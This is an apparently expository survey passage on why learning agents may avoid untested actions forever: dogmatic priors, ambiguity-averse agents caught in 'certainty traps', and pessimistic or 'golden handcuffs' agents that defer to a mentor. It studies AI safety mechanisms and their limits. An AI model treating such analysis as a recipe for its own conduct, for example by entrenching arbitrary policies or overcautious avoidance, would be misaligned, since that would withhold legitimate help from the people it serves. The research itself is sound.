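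One bad outcome can be enough to make the man give up a good path forever. Suppose a safe crossing has a reward of 1, a bite 0 and the detour 0.6, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The man starts out considering every probability of a snake from 0 to 1 equally likely, so his first estimate is one half. Crossing then has an expected reward of 0.5, less than the detour, but he crosses anyway because he may learn that the path is good. If a snake bites him the first time, his estimate rises to two thirds and he never crosses again. If the true probability is one in five, crossing has an average reward of 0.8, yet he has at least a 20% chance of ending up on the detour forever.

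The man in this example also ends up overestimating the danger, and De Lara proves that this holds generally. With these payoffs, crossing and the detour are equally good when the probability of a snake is 0.4. The index is never lower than the average payoff he expects from crossing, because he can ignore whatever he learns. He therefore stops only if his estimate of the danger is at least 0.4. If the true probability is lower than that, his final estimate must be too high.

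A man who underestimates the danger tends to correct his mistake, because he keeps crossing and the bites raise his estimate. The errors that last are mostly those of people who are too cautious, even though nothing in their preferences favours caution. De Lara suggests that optimal learning of this kind might explain some human biases, such as attachment to the status quo. His model shows that this is possible, but it includes no data on whether it happens.

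### A prior that makes every deviation look fatal

In these bandits the agent can recover from a bad trial, so greater patience makes it more willing to experiment. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's dogmatic prior relies instead on irreversible harm. Their original construction, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, uses a single hellish world that imitates the agent's whole mixture of models. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version that is easier to follow, in which each model has its own hellish counterpart.

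1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ that never randomises, however arbitrary, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Start with a prior $w$ that gives positive weight to every model in a very large class, which includes all computable worlds.
2. For each model $\nu$, define a twin $\rho_\nu$. The twin makes the same predictions as $\nu$ while the agent follows $\pi$. After the first action that $\pi$ would not have taken, the twin gives a reward of 0 forever.
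3. Move a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each model's weight to its twin and leave the model with the remaining $\varepsilon$. The twins are in the class too, so the result is still a prior that gives every model some weight.
4. Let the agent maximise expected value. While it follows $\pi$, each model and its twin predict the same things, so the agent's experience never shifts the share of the weight that the twins received.

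The agent keeps learning, but it can only find out which pair contains the true model, not which of the two it is.

With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating can be worth at most 1 under the original models and is worth exactly 0 under the twins. The value of deviating is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\cdot 1+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0=\varepsilon$$

Following $\pi$ is worth the same under each model and its twin. Write $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$ for the value that the agent would expect from continuing with $\pi$ after history $h_{<t}$ if it had kept its original prior. If

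$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) > \varepsilon$$

then the action that $\pi$ recommends is the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent would stick to a policy worth 0.02 even if every alternative were in fact worth 1.

In the running example, the argument holds even if the agent is far from certain of hell. If $\pi$ is "always take the default", following it is worth 0.6, so any $\varepsilon$ below 0.6 is small enough, and the twins need only slightly more than 40% of the weight. This is the same threshold as in the irreversible version, but it now applies to a whole class of models.

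The value of $\pi$ must stay above $\varepsilon$ at every step. If it falls to $\varepsilon$ or below, the agent may deviate from $\pi$ because it would lose little by doing so. For an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps, one can choose $\varepsilon$ small enough in advance to prevent this, so every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under some prior. For an agent that discounts an endless future, given any computable policy, some prior brings the agent's performance arbitrarily close to that policy's in every environment.

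The construction picks the policy first and then builds a prior to justify it, so it is weak evidence of how an agent with a more ordinary prior would behave. But an agent whose prior includes every computable world must give the twins some weight. How much depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, the reference computer that determines which worlds count as simple. Leike and Hutter regard that choice as an open problem. They also cite Orseau's proof that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment, because it explores too little to overcome its initial beliefs.

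### When the agent's own deviation counts as evidence

AIXI treats its own choices as separate from the world, so it does not count its decisions as evidence about which world it is in. This is why the twins need a large share of the prior, and why the policy terms cancel in the formula for the posterior odds.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents for which this separation fails. An *embedded* agent regards itself as part of the world it models. Each of its hypotheses describes a complete universe and predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards. When the agent considers an action, it infers what kind of universe it would be in if it took that action. This can help it cooperate with similar agents, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. But it can also make the agent believe that merely deviating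 from its usual policy would be strong evidence of a universe with low rewards.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs can support any deterministic policy. Their construction combines three hypotheses about an agent that follows $\pi$:

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | What follows a deviation from π |
|---|---|---|
| The true universe, in which the agent always follows π | 1 − ε − ε² | It gives deviation a probability of 0 |
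| A dogmatic universe | ε | Reward 0 forever |
| A random universe | ε² | Any observation, with equal probability |

Let $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The dogmatic universe begins with a weight of only 0.1%, and the agent's predictions about its normal life are almost exactly right. But when the agent considers what would happen if it deviated, it rules out the first hypothesis, which gives deviation a probability of 0. The other two give the same probability to everything up to and including the deviation, so the odds between them remain $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^2$, or 1,000 to 1. The agent concludes that if it deviated, it would be in the dogmatic universe with a probability of about 99.9%.

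As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0, the agent's beliefs about what happens when it follows $\pi$ become exactly true, and the agent becomes certain that deviating leads to disaster. Following $\pi$ is then self-confirming, because it is a best response to the agent's beliefs and nothing the agent sees contradicts them.

The argument does not require $\pi$ to have any minimum value. Even if following $\pi$ is worth 0, the agent expects every alternative to be worth 0 as well, and Meulemans and colleagues count a tie as a best response. The conclusion is therefore weaker than Leike and Hutter's, whose condition on rewards makes $\pi$ strictly better than any deviation. Meulemans and colleagues also prove a version for agents that don't treat their actions as evidence, so arbitrary policies can be self-confirming without embedding. Embedding adds another way for an agent to arrive at such beliefs,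 because the agent can treat its own departure from habit as a sign that something is wrong with the world.

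## Does aversion to model uncertainty make avoidance last longer?

Expected-value agents can get stuck at the default through impatience, bad luck or an unusual prior. An agent that also dislikes model uncertainty usually gets stuck more easily. How much more easily depends on which cautious rule it follows, but a moderately cautious agent sometimes learns more than an expected-value agent.

### Why patience does not move a worst-case agent

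In the recoverable version of the running example, a worst-case agent refuses even a single trial, whatever the discount factor, because the trial is worth only $0.6\gamma$ under the harmful model. It would refuse however large the possible gain, even if the benign model predicted a reward of 1,000 at every step.

The agent would be less rigid if it held a range of probabilities for the benign model, say from 0.05 to 0.95, and judged each action by its lowest expected value across that range. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule allows this because it uses a set of priors. A trial is worth more when the benign model is more probable, so only the lower end of the range, $p_{\min}$, affects the decision. The agent tries the risky action if $p_{\min}$ is at least the threshold for an expected-value agent, which is 0.130 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.015 with $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent with $p_{\min} = 0.05$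 refuses at the first discount factor and tries at the second. Patience can therefore lead a worst-case agent to try the action unless its range includes 0, as it does when the agent guards against each model separately. In the irreversible version, $p_{\min}$ must be at least 0.6 at any discount factor.

A refusal is again permanent, because the default leaves every prior in the range where it was.

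### A cautious rule that experiments

Minimax regret is another cautious rule. A policy's *regret* under a model is the best value available under that model minus the policy's value under it. The agent chooses the policy whose largest regret across the plausible set is smallest. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the regrets are as follows.

| Policy | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
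| Never try | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Try now (recoverable) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Wait one step, then try (recoverable) | 0.04 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Try now (irreversible) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait nine steps, then try (irreversible) | 0.245 | 0.232 | 0.245 |

If the agent must choose between trying now and never trying, it tries in the recoverable version, where the maximum regret is 0.06 for trying and 0.4 for never trying. It refuses in the irreversible version, where the regrets are 0.6 and 0.4. Under this rule, unlike the worst-case rule, a missed opportunity counts as a loss. In the recoverable version, the agent prefers trying to permanent avoidance whenever $0.6(1-\gamma) < 0.4$, which holds for any discount factor above one third.

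In the two rows with a delay, however, waiting splits the regret between the two models and so lowers the larger of the two. An agent that can commit to a plan would therefore wait one step in the recoverable version and nine steps in the irreversible one, and then try. But an agent that recalculates its regret from scratch at every step finds the same plan best each time, so it may put off the trial forever. Even this less cautious rule leads to experiments only if the agent sticks to its plans or has no chance to delay.

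### Between expected value and the worst case

Once the plausible set is fixed, both of these rules ignore how probable each model is. The *smooth ambiguity criterion*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, uses the probabilities and lets the strength of the aversion vary. If $U(a,\nu)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ under model $\nu$, and $w(\nu)$ is the weight of the model, the action is worth

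$$V(a)=\phi^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\phi\bigl(U(a,\nu)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is a straight line, $V$ is the ordinary expected value. If $\phi$ flattens out as payoffs rise, a model that predicts a bad payoff lowers $V$ by more than an equally probable model with a good payoff raises it. As the curve bends more sharply, $V$ approaches the lowest payoff predicted by any model with positive weight.

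A common choice is $\phi(u)=-e^{-\alpha u}$, where $\alpha$ measures the aversion. In the running example, with a weight of 0.9 on the benign model, one step of the risky action is worth 0.9 when $\alpha$ is close to 0, 0.84 at $\alpha = 1$, about 0.6 at $\alpha = 3.4$ and 0.23 at $\alpha = 10$. An agent that cares only about the current step therefore switches to the default when $\alpha$ reaches about 3.4.

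Now suppose the agent cares about the future, applies the criterion to each step's reward and adds up the discounted results. In the recoverable version, it tries the risky action as long as $\alpha$ is below about 38 with $\gamma = 0.9$, or about 384 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A patient enough agent tries it at any finite $\alpha$, and only the limiting worst-case agent never does. In the irreversible version, patience again makes no difference, and the cutoff stays at 3.4.

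### Aversion can make more habits stable

Battigalli and colleagues used the smooth criterion in 2015 to ask which patterns of behaviour can persist. They considered large populations whose members repeatedly play the same game against randomly drawn opponents. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each person's strategy is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs give the right probabilities to everything they observe while using that strategy. They may still be wrong about what other strategies would bring. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is best against what the opponents actually do.

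In the main example, player 1 can stay out for a sure payoff or enter one of two games of Matching Pennies, in which both players choose heads or tails and player 1 wants the choices to match. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. The sure payoff can be anything between 1 and 1.5, and the table uses 1.25.

| Player 1's option | If the choices match | If they differ | Average if opponents split evenly |
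|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Low-stakes game | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| High-stakes game | 4 | 0 | 2 |

An expected-value player never stays out. Whatever she believes about her opponents in the high-stakes game, she must think that one side of the coin has a probability of at least one half, and matching that side is worth at least 2. She also does not stay in the low-stakes game. People who play it for long learn how often their opponents choose heads, which in equilibrium must be half the time. They then know that the game is worth 1.5 to them, and leave for the high-stakes game, which they value at 2 or more. In equilibrium, everyone in player 1's role therefore plays for high stakes.

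A player who dislikes uncertainty may stay in the low-stakes game because she has learned its odds but has no experience of the high-stakes game. She may think the high-stakes opponents either all choose heads or all choose tails, and consider the two equally likely. Whichever side she picks then has an expected payoff of 4 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. With the exponential form of $\phi$, the high-stakes game is worth less than 1.5 to her once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.26. Her belief is wrong if the opponents split evenly, but she never sees evidence against it. At about $\alpha = 2.4$, staying out can also persist, and someone who stays out learns nothing about either game.

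The high-stakes game remains an equilibrium throughout, because people who play it know that it is worth 2. Battigalli and colleagues prove that this holds in general: greater aversion can add self-confirming equilibria but never removes any. Let $s^*$ be the strategy that a player uses in equilibrium, $U(s^*)$ its true expected payoff, and $s$ any alternative. If $\phi$ is more averse than $\psi$ and the player's beliefs stay the same, then

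$$V_\phi(s^*)=U(s^*)=V_\psi(s^*)\;\ge\;V_\psi(s)\;\ge\;V_\phi(s)$$

The two equalities hold because the player has learned the payoffs of her own strategy, so her aversion to uncertainty does not affect its value. The first inequality holds because $s^*$ is an equilibrium strategy for the less averse player. The second holds because more aversion can only lower the value of an uncertain alternative. The theorem concerns which habits could last, and does not imply that a more averse player is more likely to acquire the extra ones.

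### Hidden payoffs and coin flips

The proof assumes *observable payoffs*, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on things she observes after playing. If player 1 never finds out what she won, she learns nothing from playing the low-stakes game many times, so its familiarity no longer gives it an advantage. A worst-case player then has to stay out, because staying out gives her 1.25, which is more than the lowest payoff in either game. An expected-value player never stays out. The two players therefore have no equilibrium in common, so greater aversion to uncertainty removes some equilibria and adds others. The same problem would arise with a default whose harms are slow or hard to see, and an agent that disliked uncertainty might then have reason to abandon the default.

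Battigalli and colleagues also assume that players can't commit themselves to a random choice. If player 1 could enter the high-stakes game and let a fair coin choose heads or tails for her, her expected payoff would be 2 whatever her opponents did. This would remove the uncertainty that gave her a reason to stay out or play for low stakes. When payoffs are observable and players can commit to any random choice, aversion doesn't change which outcomes are self-confirming. The commitment must be binding, because once the coin has come up heads, an averse player faces the original uncertainty about heads and may want to back out.

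Flipping a coin to choose an action would not help the worst-case agent in the running example. Any chance of taking the risky action lowers the agent's value under the harmful model, and no other action offsets this loss. Randomising helps in Matching Pennies because heads does well exactly when tails does badly.

### Certainty traps

In *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (2019), Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues study whether learning leads to such equilibria when a single agent faces the same decision repeatedly. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, applies the smooth criterion to each step and discounts the future. The random process that determines its outcomes stays the same whatever the agent does. The model therefore fits the recoverable version of the running example but not the irreversible one, in which a bad trial changes everything that follows.

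The convergence result requires that at least one model in the agent's prior eventually agrees with the truth about everything the agent will observe. With probability 1, the agent's beliefs then settle, and it learns the true outcome probabilities of every action it keeps taking. Further exploration loses its value, so even a patient agent ends up with an action that is best for a single step given its beliefs. This outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium.

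An agent averse to uncertainty may make a plan and later not want to carry it out. Battigalli and colleagues assume that the agent foresees this and chooses each action based on what it expects to do afterwards. As a result, it may decline even easily obtained information that it knows it would not act on.

They call an action *unambiguous* if all the models the agent still considers possible give the same probabilities to its outcomes. An agent that learns only from its own payoffs learns nothing from an unambiguous action, so it can learn only from ambiguous ones, which an averse agent dislikes. They prove that if an expected-value agent would choose an unambiguous action, so would an averse agent with the same beliefs. The averse agent may then fall into a *certainty trap*, in which it keeps choosing an action it learns nothing from and never discovers a better one.

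When only one action is ambiguous, and both agents start from the same prior and face the same sequence of events, the averse agent settles on an action at least as early as the expected-value agent. If the averse agent ends up with the action that is really best, the expected-value agent does too. But the expected-value agent may also end up with the best action when the averse agent does not.

An urn example shows how much difference this can make. One third of the balls are black, and the rest are yellow or green. The agent considers it equally likely that two thirds, one third or none of the balls are yellow. At each step it bets on black or yellow, wins 1 if it is right, and learns only whether it won.

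With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.39$, the agent starts by betting on yellow. If it wins, it stays with yellow. If it loses, its estimate of the chance of yellow falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and it bets on black forever. When two thirds of the balls are yellow, one agent in three ends up betting on black forever. Doubling $\alpha$ to 2 makes even the first bet on yellow unattractive, so every agent does.

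These results compare an expected-value agent with an averse one. They do not show that a patient agent always learns less as its aversion increases. Battigalli and colleagues prove that stronger claim only for agents that care about nothing beyond the current step.

### The same resting places, but easier to reach

Aversion creates no new equilibria in the urn example. An expected-value agent that started with a more pessimistic view of yellow could also settle on black, and its experience would never contradict that view. Battigalli and colleagues prove that when exactly one action is ambiguous, expected-value agents have the same set of self-confirming actions as agents with any degree of aversion.

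This also applies to the running example, where only the risky action is ambiguous. If we consider one step at a time, the default is already self-confirming for an expected-value agent that gives the harmful model a weight of at least 0.4. Aversion widens the range of beliefs that keep an agent at the default, so a weight of only 0.1 is enough to keep a worst-case agent there.

Someone who sees only the avoidance can't tell whether pessimism or aversion to model uncertainty causes it, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to end it. Evidence that slightly favours the benign model might be enough to get a pessimistic expected-value agent to take the action, but a worst-case agent keeps avoiding it until the harmful model is no longer in its plausible set.

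### When moderate caution teaches more

The results about traps can reverse when several actions are ambiguous. Battigalli and colleagues give an example with a good model and a bad model, each with probability one half, and an agent that cares only about the current step.

| Action | Payoff under the good model | Payoff under the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Bet aggressively | 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 |
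| Bet conservatively | 5 | 4 |
| Do not bet | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Suppose the good model is true. An expected-value agent bets aggressively, because this is worth 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for the conservative bet. One time in ten it receives 0, and the probability it gives to the good model falls to 0.1. It now prefers not to bet, and since not betting provides no new evidence, it never bets again. An agent with $\alpha = 1$ bets conservatively instead. Its payoff of 5 reveals that the good model is true, and it bets aggressively from then on.

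A worst-case agent lacks this advantage. The conservative bet could pay only 4, which is less than 4.2, so the agent never bets. In this example, an agent with moderate aversion always learns the truth, an expected-value agent sometimes does, and a worst-case agent never does.

The reversal occurs because the most informative action is not the most uncertain one. Battigalli and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in applications, and conjecture that their results would extend to several ambiguous actions if the more ambiguous ones were also more informative. Such cases may be more common than they think. For instance, a small pilot study of a new treatment risks little and can reveal a lot, so a dislike of uncertainty may lead the agent to choose it.

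An averse agent may also value information highly while experimenting little. Anderson (2012) studied a bandit with one safe and one uncertain arm, and Battigalli and colleagues cite his theorem for the claim that averse agents are typically willing to pay more to remove their uncertainty altogether. Such agents may still experiment little, because they would have to accept an uncertain payoff in order to learn. Battigalli and colleagues report that Li (2019), who studied several independent arms under a version of the worst-case rule, reached conclusions consistent with theirs. However, Li varied how much uncertainty the agent perceives, while they varied how much the agent dislikes it.

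### Doubts that experience does not remove

In these examples, an agent could end its uncertainty by taking the risky action often enough. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, Pourbabaee (2021) considers an agent whose doubts would remain after any number of trials. A safe project has a known return. A new project has either a high or a low return, and random noise obscures which. The agent assigns an ordinary probability $p$ to the high return, but it does not trust its description of the noise.

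In a two-period example, an agent chooses each period between a safe project that pays 1 and a new one that pays 0 or 2, plus noise with an average of either −0.5 or 0.5. Let $p$ be the probability that the new project pays 2 before noise. In the last period, a worst-case agent assumes the lower average, so it chooses the new project only if $2p - 0.5 > 1$, or $p > 0.75$. If it knew that the noise averaged 0, any $p$ above 0.5 would be enough.

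The full model replaces the two kinds of noise with a continuous range. The agent imagines an opponent who shifts the average of the noise against it, but who pays a penalty that grows as the noise departs from the agent's reference model. Solving for the opponent's best choice shows that the agent behaves as if using the new project cost it

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\sigma^2\,\delta$$

per unit of time. Here $a$ measures its aversion, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $\delta$ how fast it discounts the future. This imaginary cost never shrinks, because evidence about the return does not remove the agent's doubts about the noise. If the cost exceeds the gap between the high return and the safe one, the agent avoids the new project even when it is certain that the return is high.

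When the cost is smaller, the agent uses the new project while $p$ is above a cutoff and switches to the safe project when $p$ falls below it. The safe project provides no evidence about the new one, so $p$ then stays fixed and the agent never switches back. Pourbabaee shows that the cutoff rises with aversion, so a more averse agent gives up after less bad news.

Hiring an expert who provides unambiguous information about the new project raises the cutoff further, so the agent stops experimenting sooner, presumably because it has less need of its own experiments. But if the expert keeps reporting while the agent uses the safe project, $p$ can rise above the cutoff again, and the agent can return to the new project.

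### Fearing that every model is wrong

In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), players also treat all their models as approximations and worry that none of them is right. To evaluate an action under a model, a player calculates the action's expected payoff under every probability distribution, adds a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the model, and takes the lowest total.

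Some of the earlier reasoning still holds. Formenti proves that making feedback less informative never removes an equilibrium and may add some, because the players' observations then rule out fewer beliefs. But the 2015 result about aversion does not hold in general. It does hold if payoffs are observable and a further assumption is made about how players measure the distance between distributions.

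One of the thesis's examples shows what goes wrong. Action H pays 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 if the opponent plays right, while action T always pays 0.5. The player sees every move and knows that opponents play left half the time, so both actions have an average payoff of 0.5. Let the penalty be the squared change in the probability $q$ of left. The two actions are then worth

$$\min_{0\le q\le 1}\bigl[q+(q-0.5)^2\bigr]=0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{0\le q\le 1}\bigl[0.5+(q-0.5)^2\bigr]=0.5$$

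The player strictly prefers T, although she has complete evidence about both actions. The proof of the 2015 theorem relied on a tested strategy having the same value whatever the player's attitude to uncertainty. Here the value of H depends on that attitude even after thorough testing.

A familiar default can lose its appeal in the same way. In the running example, a default with a guaranteed reward of 0.6 keeps its full value if the agent has no doubt about the guarantee. If the default instead yields 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the same penalty reduces its value to 0.35. The agent would then switch to an unfamiliar action that it believed would certainly yield 0.4, however long it had used the default.

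## How can an agent stop asking its mentor and still treat an action as dangerous?

An agent that watches its mentor learns what the mentor does and what happens next. Once it knows this, it has little reason to keep asking. But it has learned nothing about the results of actions that the mentor avoids, so it may still treat them as dangerous long after it stops asking. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent and proved that it behaves in both of these ways.

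### When the pessimistic agent asks

Besides its world models, the agent has *mentor-models*, the policies that the mentor might be following. At each step it does the following:

1. It forms the plausible set from its world models, using the cutoff $\beta$.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across the set, and calls that value $Y$.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior weights. It then works out $X$, the value of following that mentor-model in that world.
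4. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for instance between 0 and 2. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows the policy from step 2.

The agent therefore asks more often when it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own cautious policy. Because $Z$ can be very close to 0, even a small possible advantage sometimes makes it ask.

In the running example with $\beta = 0.95$, both models are plausible and the default gives $Y = 0.6$. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its mentor always takes the default or always takes the risky action. To ask, it must draw the benign model (probability 0.9) and the bold mentor (0.5), which together make $X = 1$. It must then draw a $Z$ below 0.4 (0.2). This happens with probability $0.9\times0.5\times0.2 = 0.09$, so the agent asks about once in eleven steps.

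If the mentor then takes the default, the agent knows that the mentor is not the bold one. From then on $X$ is 0.6, which cannot exceed $0.6 + Z$, so the agent never asks again. But the odds between the benign and harmful models are still 9 to 1, so the harmful model remains plausible and the agent still refuses the risky action.

If the mentor takes the risky action instead, the result shows which model is right. In the irreversible version, a bad result also traps the agent, so the agent's safety depends on the mentor's judgement.

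### Matching the mentor while asking less

Let $\pi^\beta$ be the agent's worst-case policy, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy, $\mu$ the true world and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. Cohen and Hutter prove that with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\,\bigl[V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr] \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_t \to 0$$

The first result means that any shortfall of the agent's own policy relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero. The proof is by contradiction. If the mentor kept having a clear advantage, the agent would keep asking with some minimum probability, and would often see what the mentor does over the next $k$ steps. All its plausible models would come to predict those steps correctly, and the agent could copy them. Any remaining advantage would then come more than $k$ steps later. This holds for every $k$, but discounting makes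 the distant future worth almost nothing, so the advantage can't last. Once it has gone, $X$ rarely exceeds $Y$ by much, and the agent rarely asks.

The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

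Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either result. If the probability of asking shrank like $1/t$, it would tend to 0, but the agent would still keep asking forever, at longer and longer intervals.

Another problem is that the first result compares the two policies from the position the agent has already reached. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that guarantees of this kind count an agent as successful even after it has fallen into a trap, because no policy could do better from there. The agent's safety therefore has to come from a separate theorem.

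### Respecting precedent

The theorem concerns an event $E$, which happens when the history so far and the next action together meet some condition. For example, $E$ could be "somebody takes the risky action". The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$. The mentor may still cause it.

The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true world until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Let $c_E$ be its prior weight divided by the prior weight of the truth. Until $E$ happens, the two models give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so their odds stay fixed:

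$$w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t}) = c_E\, w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$$

The models outside the plausible set have a combined weight of less than $1-\beta$, so if $\mu_E$ has more weight than that, it is inside the set. Any policy that would cause $E$ now then has a worst-case value of 0. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, then $Y = 0$ and the agent asks its mentor. Either way, the agent does not cause $E$ itself.

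The argument could fail if the truth lost so much weight that $\mu_E$ dropped out of the set along with it. This can happen through bad luck, when random observations happen to favour a false model. But under the true world, the quantity $1/w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$ has no tendency to rise or fall on average. A positive quantity of this kind has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$ times its starting value, a result known as Doob's inequality. The truth's weight therefore falls to $1/c$ of its prior value with a probability of at most $1/c$. Putting the pieces together gives

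$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

### How pessimistic must the agent be?

Suppose that $c_E = 0.01$, that the truth has a prior weight of 0.2, and that we accept a 5% chance of failure. Then

$$1-\beta = 0.05\times0.01\times0.2 = 0.0001$$

so $\beta$ must be 0.9999. This is easy to check. With a probability of at least 95%, the truth's weight always stays above a twentieth of 0.2, which is 0.01. The weight of $\mu_E$ then stays above $0.01\times0.01 = 0.0001$, which is enough to keep it in the plausible set.

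Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could choose every action at first, so that the truth gains weight before the agent acts alone. If this raised $w(\mu)$ from 0.2 to nearly 1, a $\beta$ of about 0.9995 would be enough. But this initial period would not change $c_E$, because the truth and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions as long as the mentor avoids $E$.

$c_E$ depends on the prior and may be tiny for events that take a long description. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. If describing $E$ takes 20 extra bits, $c_E$ is about one millionth, and with the other numbers unchanged, $\beta$ must exceed 0.99999999. A designer who fixes $\beta$ in advance therefore gets better protection against simple events than against complicated ones.

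The theorem also limits how hard $E$ can be to detect. The agent's models include every world that a computer could simulate within certain limits on time and memory. Since $\mu_E$ has to check for $E$ at every step as well as simulate the world, the check must fit within a somewhat tighter time limit. The theorem's main advantage is that nobody has to write $E$ down or even think of it beforehand. For the same reason, the theorem applies to harmless and beneficial novelties as well as disasters.

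If $E$ is "an action that the mentor would never take", the mentor never causes it and the agent probably never causes it first, so it probably never happens. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) gives a related result for an agent that imitates a demonstrator. If there is an upper bound on the probability that the demonstrator causes some event, there is also one for the imitator. This is useful because real mentors can rarely promise that something will never happen.

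### Why the agent stops asking but stays afraid

The models $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ can both stay in the plausible set forever. This is consistent with the merging of opinions, because the models differ only about policies that cause $E$, which the agent does not follow.

When the agent decides whether to ask, it compares its own cautious policy with what the mentor might do. If neither policy causes $E$, each has the same value under $\mu$ as under $\mu_E$, so the disagreement about $E$ has no effect on the comparison. The agent stops asking once it understands what happens when it or its mentor acts as usual. It keeps avoiding $E$ because $\mu_E$ still predicts disaster and nobody has tested that prediction. This works only if $\beta$ is high enough to keep $\mu_E$ in the set.

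### An imagined loss

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen obtain similar caution without a worst-case rule. Their agent maximises expected value under a Bayesian prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal.

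In the irreversible version of the running example, suppose the harmful model predicts $-L$ forever instead of 0. Trying the risky action is then worth $0.9 - 0.1L$, which is less than the default's 0.6 for any $L$ above 3. An expected-value agent that would have tried the action at once now stays at the default, even though the probabilities of the two models are the same.

A mentor takes over in two situations. If the best expected value the agent can find is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action for that step. A mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn from it. At step $t$, if no such episode is under way, one begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for

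$$\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

steps. The episodes become rarer but longer. They have to be long because a mentor's policy may pay off only after some time, and a short demonstration would miss this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode lasts about 115 steps at step 1,000 and about 345 steps at step one billion.

The share of steps on which a mentor is in control because of these episodes tends to 0, but it can take a long time to become small:

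| Step | Chance that an episode begins | Mentor's share of steps, γ = 0.9 | Mentor's share of steps, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 56% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 19% | 70% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

A patient agent would therefore still spend most of its time under a mentor's control after a million steps. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to prove a theorem, and a practical system might use a different one.

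The theorem gives a rate, which the 2020 paper could not. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, the agent's value may be at least $\varepsilon$ below that of its best mentor at some of the first $T$ steps, but the expected number of such steps grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so their share of the total tends to zero. The comparison excludes mentors whom the agent almost never selects.

The expected number of steps on which the value is −1 or lower is at most

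$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

for the whole of the agent's life. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prior weight of 0.2 on the truth, this is about 161,000 steps. The real number may be much lower, but the bound suggests that a larger imagined loss could mean many more interruptions.

### Why only a mentor can go first

Ebtekar and Cohen use a prior that includes every world a computer program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of these programs imitate the true world until a certain condition is met and then give $-L$ forever. If a short program can recognise the moment when $E$ first happens, the worlds in which $E$ leads to disaster have a share $p$ of the posterior that is not too small. The value of causing $E$ is then at most

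$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)p$$

This is −1 or lower once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is a share of 0.2% when $L = 999$. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses to cause $E$. The dogmatic prior also relied on a hell, but that hell had a reward of 0 and so needed a large share of the weight. A small share is enough here because the imagined loss is so large.

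Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. There is a constant $C$ such that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit doubles the loss that the designer must build in.

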